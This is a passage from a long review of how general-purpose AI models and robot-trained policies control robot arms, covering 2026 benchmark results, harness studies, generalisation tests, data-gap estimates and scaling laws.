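*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual movements in 12 benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each movement, and a separate instance of Astra judged from the pictures whether the movement had worked. Failed grasps were the most common problem in general tasks, while poor alignment was the main problem in tasks where parts had to fit tightly. Astra eventually corrected 57.7% of its failures, and about half of its successful episodes included at least one failed movement.

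Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure can understate these errors, because the researchers compared each movement with Astra's own stated purpose. If Astra misread the instruction and stated that it would pick up the wrong cup, picking up that cup counted as a success.

### Real robot arms

Unlike real robot arms, simulated ones don't sag, overheat or break. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but they stopped because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though no one was hurt. Astra fully completed a task in only one of the 33 trials they kept. These trials are too few and too unevenly chosen to give a reliable success rate, but the damage shows that a model that scores well in simulation can still be unsafe on a real robot.

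Leet and colleagues at Robocurve completed a larger test in October. They connected nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a real two-armed robot and gave them six RoboDojo tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task at each of its settings, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The harness limited how far an arm could move in one action to prevent sudden swings.

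The best models scored between 45% and 48%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. These scores include partial credit. For instance, putting one of three objects into a safe earned 25%, and a model got 100% only if it put in all three and closed the lid. Their rates of completing whole tasks were much lower, although the five strongest models stacked the bowls on at least 70% of their attempts.

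The bowls' sides were so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading whether or not it was holding one. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while weaker models often mistook a successful grasp for a miss, let go and wasted actions grasping it again.

Another instance of Astra graded every attempt from video. It could have made mistakes, but it did not put its own attempts first.

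Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got much higher success rates from Astra with the same make of arm. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight task set-ups. It turned six dice to show a chosen number in all ten attempts, and successfully threw an object at a target in nine out of ten. It folded a towel every time when it used one arm after the other, but only three times out of five when it moved both at once.

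Astra had three advantages in these trials. It could take up to two hours, use a depth camera, and write and run programs as it worked. The comparison suggests that the limit of 40 actions hurt the models' performance in the Robocurve test. Leet and colleagues think so too, because their models usually chose a suitable next step and seldom got stuck. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed.

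### A doubling every 54 days

Leet and colleagues fitted a trend to the models that set a new record when they came out, from July to October 2026. The best score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. If the trend continued from Gemini's 48.4%, the best score $t$ days later would be

$$48.4\% \times 2^{\,t/53.9}$$

At this rate, the score would reach 96.8% after 54 days and 193.6% after 108, but the test has a maximum of 100%. Progress on this measure therefore has to slow soon, even if the models keep improving just as fast. The trend is also based on less than four months and a handful of models. And because the researchers decided how many points each stage was worth, a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as capable.

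Speed and cost have no such ceiling, and they also improved quickly. The best model in July completed 12.4 stages of a task per hour, while the fastest in September completed 54.4. The lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38. Different models set the speed and cost records.

The trend is most useful as evidence that OpenAI's models were not the only ones to improve. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all did far better than models released in July.

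### Finding the object matters more than planning the movement

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, a study from November, tried to find out why Astra can control a robot at all. They changed one feature of the harness at a time and measured the effect on 20 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. These changes helped most:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
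| Run 8 steps of a movement before looking again, instead of 15 | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Use extra-high reasoning effort instead of medium | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Send sharper pictures (640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126) | 65.0% | 83.3% |
| Allow several movements in one reply | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Let Astra correct movements proposed by a robot policy | 90.0% | 96.7% |

Advice was less useful, with success falling from 65% to 60% when the researchers added twelve reminders based on earlier failures. Asking for a written plan first didn't help either.

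The finished system succeeded 83.3% of the time across all 120 tasks in the RoboLab benchmark. The next best system, which also used Astra, succeeded 57.1% of the time, so the harness makes a large difference. The best dedicated policy succeeded 42.9% of the time. The finished system could ask a vision-language-action model for suggestions, so its score may not reflect direct control alone. But the suggestions added only four successes in 60 attempts on the smaller set of tasks, so Astra was probably responsible for most of the result.

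Wu and colleagues then tested two explanations. One was that Astra had learned how robots move, in which case it should do well when it has to specify the movement in detail. Instead, its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when it had to give the joint angles itself, without inverse kinematics, and from 58.3% to 40.0% when it had to write out every small step of a path instead of a target a few steps ahead.

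The other explanation for Astra's success is that it can tell where things are. The researchers asked it to estimate the positions of objects from pictures. With sharper pictures, its average error fell from 14.1 cm to 9.1 cm, and its success at the tasks also rose. In failed grasps, the gripper was on average 11 cm from the target, about the same as the error in Astra's estimates.

Berman and colleagues had already found more direct evidence for this explanation. They gave models a marker that could be moved around the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and measure its distance. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The marker gave no information about how to move, so many of the model's failures must have come from not knowing exactly where things were.

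An error of 9 cm is still enough to miss a cup completely. Astra can succeed anyway because it looks again as it gets closer. When Wu and colleagues let it do this, its average error fell to 7.2 cm. This is one reason shorter movements between pictures helped.

High reasoning effort gave more accurate position estimates than medium effort but a lower success rate (51.7% compared with 58.3%), which suggests that success does not depend on perception alone. However, the difference is only four attempts out of 60, so it may be due to chance.

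The robots in these experiments still relied on knowledge of movement, which was in the conventional software that turned Astra's targets into smooth motion. That division of labour suits a simple gripper moving objects around a table, but Wu and colleagues accept that skilled hands, walking and the use of touch need more. Even on a table, their real robot sometimes failed. It stacked blocks and packed fruit in all ten attempts, but succeeded at a dish-washing task in only two of five, because it had trouble locating a small switch on the tap.

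### Robot policies as tools

A general-purpose model interprets instructions well but controls a robot's movements clumsily, and many robot policies have the opposite strengths. The model could use a policy as a tool, but it would have to judge when the policy is reliable.

Berman and colleagues paired their models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement. The models could accept, change or replace the proposal. All of them did much better than they had alone but worse than MolmoAct by itself, partly because they rejected good proposals. The best combinations sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all.

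Astra made the opposite mistake. When Wu and colleagues let it choose when to hand control to the policy, it handed over most of the work, even when the policy's movements were unreliable, and the success rate fell from 90.0% to 58.3%. Astra did better when it had to review every proposed movement, as in the last row of the table above.

Yao and colleagues also let Astra call on a policy, which raised its success rate from 46.7% to 53.0% with π0.5 and to 56.0% with InternW0-Δ, a world action model (a policy that predicts future video frames and movements together). Both policies more than halved the text Astra had to process per success. But 56.0% is barely above the 55.3% that OpenWAM-α achieved without a general-purpose model. Astra relied on the policies even for tasks they rarely completed, and it often dropped objects when it took back control. Neither Astra nor the policies could do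 the high-precision tasks, so combining them did not help there.

### Delay, cost and why convenience might win

A model given pictures usually takes 5 to 15 seconds to reply without reasoning and 15 to 60 seconds with extensive reasoning, according to Berman and colleagues. A parcel on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second would travel at least half a metre before the model's next command. Long pauses can also overheat the robot's motors, as sometimes happened when Gemini 4 Argon left an arm outstretched while thinking.

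Paying more can make the models somewhat faster. At OpenAI's fastest setting, Astra completed a stage of a task every 1.1 minutes in the Robocurve test, for $4.51. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38. In the trials by Jia and colleagues, a successful attempt took between 11 and 51 minutes on average, depending on the task, and cost between $7 and $24. When they let Astra group several operations together, an assembly task that had taken 37 minutes took less than eight and cost $3.82, though that would still be slow for a factory.

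A model can also get around the delay by writing a program that reacts faster than it can. Jia's throwing task needed this kind of preparation, because the gripper had to open at the right moment of a swing. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new commands to the joints 20 times a second. After 33 practice runs, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", where it lost points for both wrong and missing notes. It scored only 0.60 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne after 150 runs. Delay therefore doesn't rule out fast movement, as long as the model can work out beforehand what the program will need to do, but it remains a serious obstacle when something unexpected happens quickly.

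Isola thinks general-purpose models could spread through robotics even if they perform worse than dedicated systems. Engineers usually fit each type of robot with its own customised model, which is slow and takes deliberate effort. With a general-purpose model, a manufacturer would only have to give the model access to the robot's sensors and motors, perhaps through a software update. Each new version of the model would improve every connected robot at once.

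The studies support this argument's claim about convenience. Leet and colleagues could swap nine models on the same robot without retraining any of them, and Zhang and colleagues used Astra with several different arms. But the damaged equipment shows that a robot can be easy to connect and still be unsafe to use. Isola himself warns that such connections could be vulnerable to hacking.

### Did Astra learn from robot data?

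Several of these studies describe Astra's performance as zero-shot, and Yao and colleagues write that leading models can control robots "without robot-specific training". But the researchers who tested Astra can confirm only that they did not adjust its weights themselves. OpenAI, which trained the model, could have included robot recordings in the training data or used reinforcement learning with simulated robots, and the results would still count as zero-shot. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Astra's training included material related to the benchmark.

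The jump from 0.88% for GPT-5.5 to 22.48% for Astra could have come from robot data that OpenAI added between the two, or just from a large improvement in judging positions from pictures. Anthropic's and Google's models improved over the same period, which fits a general advance in perception, but the companies could also have added similar data at about the same time.

The experiments by Wu and colleagues are some evidence against Astra having been trained heavily on recorded robot movements. Such recordings are full of joint angles and step-by-step paths, which Astra handled badly, and Astra's movements followed different patterns from those of π0.5. But all the findings are consistent with training that taught Astra to choose gripper targets or to locate objects in three dimensions.

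The implications of Astra's success for the argument about embodiment depend on how much robot data it was trained on. If it had none, it learned enough from people's text and pictures to use an unfamiliar arm. If it had a lot, its success is better evidence of how well a large model can learn from robot data. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much robot data it used and testing a version of the model trained without it.

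### What this means for the claim that models need bodies

Astra has stacked blocks, folded towels and assembled parts with real robot arms, so LeCun's description of current systems as "completely helpless" in the physical world no longer fits. Critics who predicted that a model without a body would fail at physical tasks were largely right about the models of early 2026, but their prediction is now wrong as a general forecast. A narrower version still holds, because no general-purpose model in these studies was reliable at tasks that require a close fit or quick reactions, and none had shown that it could keep a humanoid balanced by controlling its joints.

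The results are also compatible with a modest version of the view that intelligence requires action. Astra found the scissors by moving, looking and correcting itself, and the stronger models tested their grip on a bowl by lifting it. The models needed a body to find out about the particular object in front of them, though they may not have needed one to learn how to do such things.

All the models that did well had visual input, so these results don't show that text alone is enough. When Wu and colleagues took away the wrist camera and left Astra with a single view of the table, its success rate fell from 65% to 30%. Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they were bad at reading positions from pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were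 using information from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

Even those descriptions came from a model that could process images. Researchers could test what a model can learn from text alone by giving one trained without images the exact coordinates of every object. If it could then stack the bowls, it would have learned enough from text about how to handle them, and would lack only the ability to locate them.

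## Models trained on robot data and how far they generalise

Most companies that want a general-purpose robot train a model on recordings of robots or people at work. These models are faster than GPT-6 Astra, and the best are more precise, but they handle unfamiliar situations poorly. Many that succeed more than nine times out of ten on a test resembling their training almost always fail when someone moves the objects.

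### How a vision-language model learns to move

A vision-language-action model has usually learned what a mug looks like from captioned pictures before it trains on robot recordings. Google's RT-2 established this approach in 2023 by predicting movements the same way it predicts words. Its developers divided the range of each number in a movement command, such as how far to move the gripper forward, into 256 bins and gave each bin a token. If the range is 10 cm, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide.

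In Google's own tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could pick out the extinct animal from a group of toys, although no robot recording had taught it about extinction. RT-2 could apply the skills it learned from robot recordings to new things, but Google's researchers noted that it learned no new movements from the text and pictures on the web.

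Predicting movements one token at a time is slow. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers for each time step, so a chunk of 50 steps contains 700 numbers. Physical Intelligence, an American company, avoided this in its 2024 model π0 by adding a smaller network that produces the whole chunk at once. This network, called the action expert, relies on flow matching, which many image generators also use.

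### From random noise to a command

In flow matching, the network learns to turn random numbers into movements. For each training example, a program takes a recorded chunk of movements $A$ and an equally long list of random numbers $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

$$A_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s A$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movements). The network $v_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture, the value of $s$, the robot's observations $o$ and the instruction $l$. It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. Training drives down

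$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A_s, s, o, l) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many recordings, random lists and values of $s$.

One of the 700 numbers is the distance in centimetres that a gripper should move forward in the first time step. If the recording has 1.2 for this distance and the random number is −0.8, then at $s = 0.25$ the network receives 0.75 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.3. The correct output is 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0. If the network outputs 1.5, the squared error is (2.0 − 1.5)² = 0.25, and training shifts the weights to reduce it.

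On a working robot, where there is no recording to aim for, the program starts with new random numbers. It runs the network to get a direction, moves the numbers a fifth of the way along it, and repeats these two steps four more times. If one number starts at −0.8 and the network outputs 2.0 for it each time, the number moves to −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1.2. The other 699 numbers change at the same time. The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again with new random numbers.

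Starting from noise helps when several movements would work. If half the demonstrations go round a vase to the left and half to the right, a network trained to give one best guess may average them and steer the robot into the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to a path on the left and others to one on the right.

### Predicting the video as well

A world action model usually starts from a video generator. Researchers hope that a network that has learned how scenes change will need less robot data to learn which movements change them. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such model, DreamZero, generates video and movements together, while another, Cosmos Policy, puts future images, movements and estimates of success into one shared representation.

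Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, describe a model, VPP2, that works as follows:

1. A separate vision-language model turns a request into a detailed instruction for the next step, naming the object and the hand to use.
2. A video model with 14 billion parameters predicts the next eight seconds, in the form of vectors. This takes about 0.12 seconds.
3. An action module with 0.9 billion parameters uses the video model's internal activations to turn noise into two seconds of movements. This takes another 0.1 seconds.
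4. The robot moves, and the cycle repeats.

The video model trains with the same kind of loss as above, applied to video instead of movements, so it can learn from clips without movement commands, including clips of people. Only the action module has to be trained with those commands.

Even a good video generator needs further training to show robots following instructions reliably. When Guo and colleagues gave the original video model 50 pictures of robots with instructions, only 4% of its videos showed the robot doing what it was told. After they trained it on detailed captions and clips of complete actions, 90% did. A version trained on fixed-length clips, which often cut an action short, reached 42%. An OpenAI model judged these videos, and people who compared them in pairs also preferred VPP2's.

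On a real two-armed robot, VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at ten kinds of task without further training for them. Guo and colleagues trained two other models on the same data for comparison. The vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 40.0%, and Fast-WAM, a world action model like VPP2, scored 20.5%. Predicting video therefore doesn't guarantee better control, and how developers train the video model seems to matter a great deal. All three models had trained on this type of robot, so the test doesn't show whether their skills transfer to a different body.

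### How LIBERO rewarded memorised routines

A model that controls a robot may have to handle a new object, room, instruction, task or robot body. Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with the others, and the most popular test of robot policies hardly covers any of them.

LIBERO is a test made up of simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. Its instructions, objects and surroundings are the same as in the training recordings, and the objects start in almost the same places. Recent models score well above 90% on average, according to *RageVLA* (2026).

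In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made controlled changes to the tasks to find out what such scores meant. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle had been. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" made almost no difference. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when instructed to do both.

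OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 mostly failed when the objects moved or the task changed slightly. When objects moved, the best result was π0.5's 38% on one group of tasks, where the other two scored zero. The models often did better when only an object's colour or the wording of the instruction changed, but this is poor evidence of understanding, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that doesn't use it.

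*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting position cut models' success rates from 95% to below 30%. The models also tended to ignore instructions completely.

These failures show what the models learned from LIBERO, but the models may have been able to learn more. If the bottle is always in the same place, memorising a route to it works as well as looking for it. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) reports a method that adapts a policy to new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds with only one demonstration per task. If so little data is enough, the policy probably had most of the skill already.

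Changing the training also helps. RageVLA's developers put every object and fixture in random positions, reworded every instruction, and gave the policy each object's position as an input. They claim that the model, which has only 0.21 billion parameters, achieves the best result of any vision-language-action model on LIBERO-PRO. The policy moves differently when they alter the positions it receives, so it is not replaying a route. The far larger VPP2 scored 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO after training for the benchmark, while the best rival that Guo and colleagues tested scored 11.0%. Memorisation is therefore a common but avoidable result of this kind of training.

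### What RoboDojo tests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a harder shared test in July. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | New backgrounds, lighting, objects and up to 25 items of clutter |
| Memory | 6 | Picking an object that matches one now out of sight |
| Long sequences | 8 | Sorting several objects, sometimes passing them between arms |
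| Precision | 8 | Inserting tubes into narrow holes |
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | Using familiar skills for goals that no demonstration showed |

Developers get 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks, but none for the open-ended group. The demonstrations and 100 extra recordings in varied scenes total 20.66 hours. A policy's overall success rate is the average of its rates in the five groups.

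The best of the 30 policies in the July paper succeeded 8.80% of the time, compared with 76.03% for people operating the same simulated robot. These operators each had over 1,000 hours of practice and had helped build the training data, so they set a high standard, but their results show that the tasks were possible.

By 10 September DM0.5, the robot-trained policy that came closest to Astra, had reached 19.34%. It led the other robot-trained policies because of the six memory tasks, on which none of the others in the top ten exceeded 13%. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would have come fourth among them, behind GalaxeaVLA (G0.5), Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and OpenWAM-α. In October VPP2 reached 32.26%, in a test its developers ran themselves after training it for the benchmark. The best scores rose quickly but remained well below the human operators' rate.

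Scores from different teams are hard to compare closely. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports 8.83% for π0.5, while Chen and colleagues measured 6.91%. Its figure for π0 is more than twice theirs. A gap of two percentage points between policies may come from differences in setup.

### What happens when the scene changes

The generalisation tasks compare a familiar scene with randomised ones. These are scores out of 100, with partial credit, for some of the policies in the July paper:

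| Policy | Familiar scene | Randomised scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 92.9% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67.2% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72.2% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy | 10.28 | 0.41 | 96.0% |

Spatial Forcing is a version of π0.5 with extra training in 3D perception. The extra training apparently helped a little, but nearly every policy lost most of its score.

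The last stage of training may cause part of the problem. The demonstrations of these tasks all show the same plain scene, and only the 100 extra recordings vary it. A policy that could cope with clutter before this stage might lose that ability after being trained on one tidy scene. The table measures how well a policy generalises after narrow training, which matters to anyone adapting a robot to a particular job, but it may understate what the model could do beforehand.

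Open-ended instructions, where Astra had its largest lead, were even harder for these policies. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), DM0.5, π0.5 and DreamZero each failed all 400 attempts. A 9-billion-parameter vision-language model tuned for robot control did best, with 19 successes (4.75%). Training had covered the required skills, so the policies must have had trouble connecting a new request to a skill they had learned.

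Many policies also continued after a mistake without correcting it. In a task that involved inserting a key, they often failed to line up the key or pass it between the arms, then made the insertion movement anyway. Training by imitation makes this more likely, because demonstrations seldom show what to do after such a failure.

On 18 tasks with real robots, people succeeded every time, while the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time. Another policy, DM0, earned no points in 180 attempts and moved so erratically that staff had to supervise it closely or intervene. The policies' ranking only partly matched their ranking in simulation, though the real and simulated tasks also differed. Nvidia reports a closer match for its own simulated test, RoboLab, whose rankings correlate strongly with those from a test on real robots.

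### Finding the objects accounts for much of the difficulty

A program without any neural network has since outperformed all of these policies. In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write, test and correct a library of ordinary code for RoboDojo. The finished code succeeded 70.24% of the time with no model running.

The code compares the camera image with the known shape of each object and finds the position and angle that fit best. It stores these in memory and calculates every movement from them. RoboDojo publishes the shapes, but a robot in an ordinary kitchen would not have them, and each task needs a little code of its own. The program therefore generalises only to new arrangements of known objects, and could not handle an unknown object or a task for which no code had been written.

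But its success suggests that the learned policies lack precise information about where things are, since fairly simple rules are enough for most of the tasks once the code has exact positions. RageVLA's small policy also coped with moved objects after its developers supplied the objects' positions, and Wu and colleagues found that Astra's success depended heavily on locating things. Much of the policies' apparent inability to adapt their movements may come from not seeing precisely where to make them.

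### What companies report from their own tests

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that shared tests are expensive to run because they need either large-scale simulation or actual robots. Much of the most encouraging evidence therefore comes from companies that choose their own test tasks.

The best-known result for new rooms is from Physical Intelligence, which reported in April 2025 that π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. With about 100 training locations, the model did nearly as well in the test homes as one that had trained in them. This contrasts with π0.5's results in RoboDojo's randomised scenes, probably in part because the company trained it in many varied homes for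 the kinds of chores it later tested, whereas the model's RoboDojo training data came almost entirely from one scene.

Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on one robot after seeing demonstrations of them only on another. The robots included Apollo, a humanoid. Skild AI said the same year that it had trained a controller on 100,000 different simulated bodies, and showed it adapting to robots with damaged legs. Skild's result concerns walking, which is a different problem from working out how to open an unfamiliar jar. RoboDojo's real-robot test doesn't measure how well skills transfer between bodies, because each type of arm had its own tasks and its own trained version of each policy.

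*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by Generalist AI in August 2026, reports that a robot can sometimes perform a new task after a single demonstration. A person demonstrates the task for 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot immediately attempts the task, with no change to the model's weights. Across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small updates to its weights, based on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

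Generalist AI says it did not train GEN-1.5 to learn this way. That makes the result more interesting, because language models also began to learn from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. Astra, by contrast, did worse on RoboDojo when Zhang and colleagues added a demonstration to its prompt. They list Skild AI's S1, along with GEN-1.5, as a robot model that works from one example.

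Some of Generalist AI's other examples show broader generalisation. After practising sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 did it with a banana. Given a dustpan, it used that to lift the block and tip it into the bowl, a different method from the one it had been shown. The company searched descriptions of 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing very similar. But that search could miss the same motion described in different words, and the company gives no success rates for these examples.

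The company ran all these tests itself, on tasks that last only a few seconds. Ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company describes such training as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, GEN-1.5's earlier training already covered most of the movements it needed, and the demonstration indicated which to use.

### The 100,000-year data gap

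The usual explanation for these limits is a shortage of data. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "100,000-year data gap", after the time a person would need to read the text that a large language model trains on. At 240 words a minute, day and night, a reader would get through

$$100{,}000 \times 525{,}600 \text{ min} \times 240 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ words}$$

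or about 17 trillion tokens, which is a realistic amount for a large model of the mid-2020s. LeCun's 400,000 years is a similar estimate if his reader stops after about eight hours a day and reads somewhat more text.

In hours, 100,000 years is about 876 million. This table compares that with several collections of data for robots:

| Collection | Hours | Goldberg's figure is larger by |
|---|---|---|
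| π0's robot recordings (2024) | about 10,000 | 88,000 times |
| Whole industry, according to ACE Robotics' chairman (2026) | about 100,000 | 8,800 times |
| Generalist AI's training data (April 2026) | about 500,000 | 1,750 times |
| ACE Robotics' target, if "tens of millions" means at least 10 million | 10,000,000 | 88 times |

The industry total is smaller than Generalist AI's 500,000 hours, apparently because it leaves out recordings of people. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* describes those hours as motion data captured from people.

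Generalist AI's own totals are at least consistent over time. In November 2025 it reported 270,000 hours of data and said it was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would have had 480,000 about 21 weeks later.

An hour of RoboDojo's recordings holds far more data than an hour of reading. Our reader covers 14,400 words in an hour, while an hour of the recordings contains 90,000 time steps, each with pictures and the state of the robot. But most of the robot data is repetitive, because the 20.66 hours contain the same 34 tasks a hundred times each, whereas few paragraphs in a library are near-copies of one another. The gap in variety between the library and the recordings could therefore be even larger than the gap in hours.

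Collecting Goldberg's 876 million hours of data looks hopeless if only robots can supply it. A thousand teleoperators working 40 hours a week would need about 420 years to record that much, but a million workers wearing sensors while doing their ordinary jobs could do it in about 22 weeks. This is why so many developers now want to train robots on data recorded from people.

### Learning from people's movements

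A video of someone making a sandwich shows what to do but doesn't include the joint angles or motor commands that a robot's policy has to output. A five-fingered hand also moves differently from a two-fingered gripper. Developers get around these problems in three main ways.

One way to collect training data is to have people work with handheld grippers like the robot's. The device records its position and how far it is open, so the recording already has roughly the form the robot needs. Generalist AI uses such devices.

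Another approach is to estimate the position of the hands from video and convert it into the robot's coordinates. Datasets often use conflicting coordinate conventions. Moving left might increase the first number in one and decrease the second in another, so a model trained on both would get contradictory examples. Guo and colleagues therefore aligned the workspace and hand directions across their two-armed robots and the people in their recordings.

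The third is to use the video only to teach a model how scenes change, as world action models can. VPP2's training videos included both robots and people, and the model could predict plausible videos of robots it had never trained on. But Guo and colleagues tested its control of real movements only on a familiar robot body, so its videos of unfamiliar robots don't show that it could operate them.

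Physical Intelligence tested transfer from people more directly in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). It added recordings of people to π0.5's training and tested the robot on things shown only in those recordings. Performance nearly doubled, but only if the model had first trained on a wide range of robot data. This suggests that recordings of people can extend what a robot policy does without replacing the robot data, at least for 2025 models, though the company was evaluating its own model.

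### What the scaling laws measure

Robot researchers have looked for a power law like the one that relates a language model's errors to the amount of training data. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{failure rate} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ measures the amount or variety of data and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast failures decline. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time in new rooms after training in 32 rooms, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. To fail only 1% of the time, it would need $10^{1/0.5} = 100$ times as many rooms, or 3,200. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, it would need 320,000.

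Lin and colleagues looked for a scaling law in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 attempts on real robots. Performance followed a rough power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. The number of demonstrations mattered much less, and once a policy had seen enough in one room, more from that room hardly helped. By choosing a good variety of rooms and objects, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects.

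Generalist AI says its earlier model, GEN-0, was the first to show that scaling laws exist in robotics. Lin and colleagues had published theirs a year before, so the claim holds at most for large models trained on many tasks. The company reports that performance on every task it tracked improved together as training grew. GEN-1.5's error in predicting the next movement also kept falling over eight months of training. But the company measured this error on held-out recordings from its own collection, and a model can get better at predicting those simply because its training data covers more of the situations in them.

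Lin's law has a similar limit. It describes how a policy for pouring water improves in new kitchens as it trains in more kitchens, but it doesn't cover whether that training helps the policy fold a shirt.

### Broader ability or wider coverage?

Most of this evidence fits the view that robot data widens the range of situations policies can handle. Policies do well in new rooms after training in many rooms, and with moved objects after training with objects in many positions. In RoboDojo's tests, policies almost always failed to apply familiar skills under new instructions, which the training data did not cover. The RT-2 paper described the same limit in 2023, reporting that web data extended what the robot could recognise but not how it could move.

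Training data that covers more objects and tasks could still be enough to make robots useful. Households contain a limited variety of drawers, taps and shirts, and a model trained on most kinds would seldom encounter anything entirely new. Much of the apparent breadth of language models may likewise come from the coverage of their training data, as Chollet argued, although by 2026 the best models could also learn unfamiliar games.

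The results from GEN-1.5 and VPP2 are the best signs of broader generalisation. Learning a task from a single demonstration is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because the model needs so little experience of the task. In his terms, though, a model trained on half a million hours of people using their hands starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. The results would be stronger evidence if outsiders chose the tasks and knew what the training data contained.

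Generalist AI could test whether models trained on more robot data learn something general about handling objects or only add to the list of things they have practised. It could remove every recording of one kind of movement, such as twisting, and train models on increasing amounts of the remaining data. If the models were learning something general, those trained on more data would need fewer demonstrations to learn to open a jar, whereas if they were only adding to the list, they would all need about the same number.

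## Does robot training make a model more capable outside robotics?

A test like the twisting one would show whether robot data helps a model learn other movements. The expectation that robots will lead to general intelligence depends on robot data also helping with much more distant tasks, such as fixing software or answering chemistry questions.

There is a reason to expect some benefit, since acting can teach a model about causes that it could not learn by watching. But computing power spent on robot recordings is not available for text, pictures or code. The fair measure is therefore

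$$\Delta = S(\text{with robot data}) - S(\text{with other data instead})$$

where $S$ is a model's score on tests that involve no robot. The two models should have the same design and use the same amount of computation. Comparing a new robot model with an older chatbot would not do, because the newer model may be better for many other reasons.

### PaLM-E and the loss of language

Google's PaLM-E was an early attempt to build one model for robots, pictures and text. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) connected the text-only model PaLM to an image encoder and trained the combined model on a mixture of data. Only 8.9% of it came from robots, and most of the rest was pictures with text. PaLM-E produced only text. Given a description of a spilled drink, it might output "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and separate policies moved the robot.

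The mixture helped with robot planning. In one simulated setting, the model had only 320 examples of each of two tasks, grasping and stacking. A version trained on that setting alone planned correctly 31% and 33% of the time, compared with about 74% on both tasks for the version trained on the full mixture. The mixture added both web pictures and data from other robots, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

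The effect on language was much worse, at least in the smaller models. These are average scores on 21 language tests before and after the new training:

| PaLM-E's size (parameters) | Understanding, before → after | Generating answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 64.7 → 55.0 | 32.4 → 4.1 |
| 84 billion | 72.3 → 69.2 | 47.8 → 18.4 |
| 562 billion | 78.2 → 78.5 | 53.8 → 51.7 |

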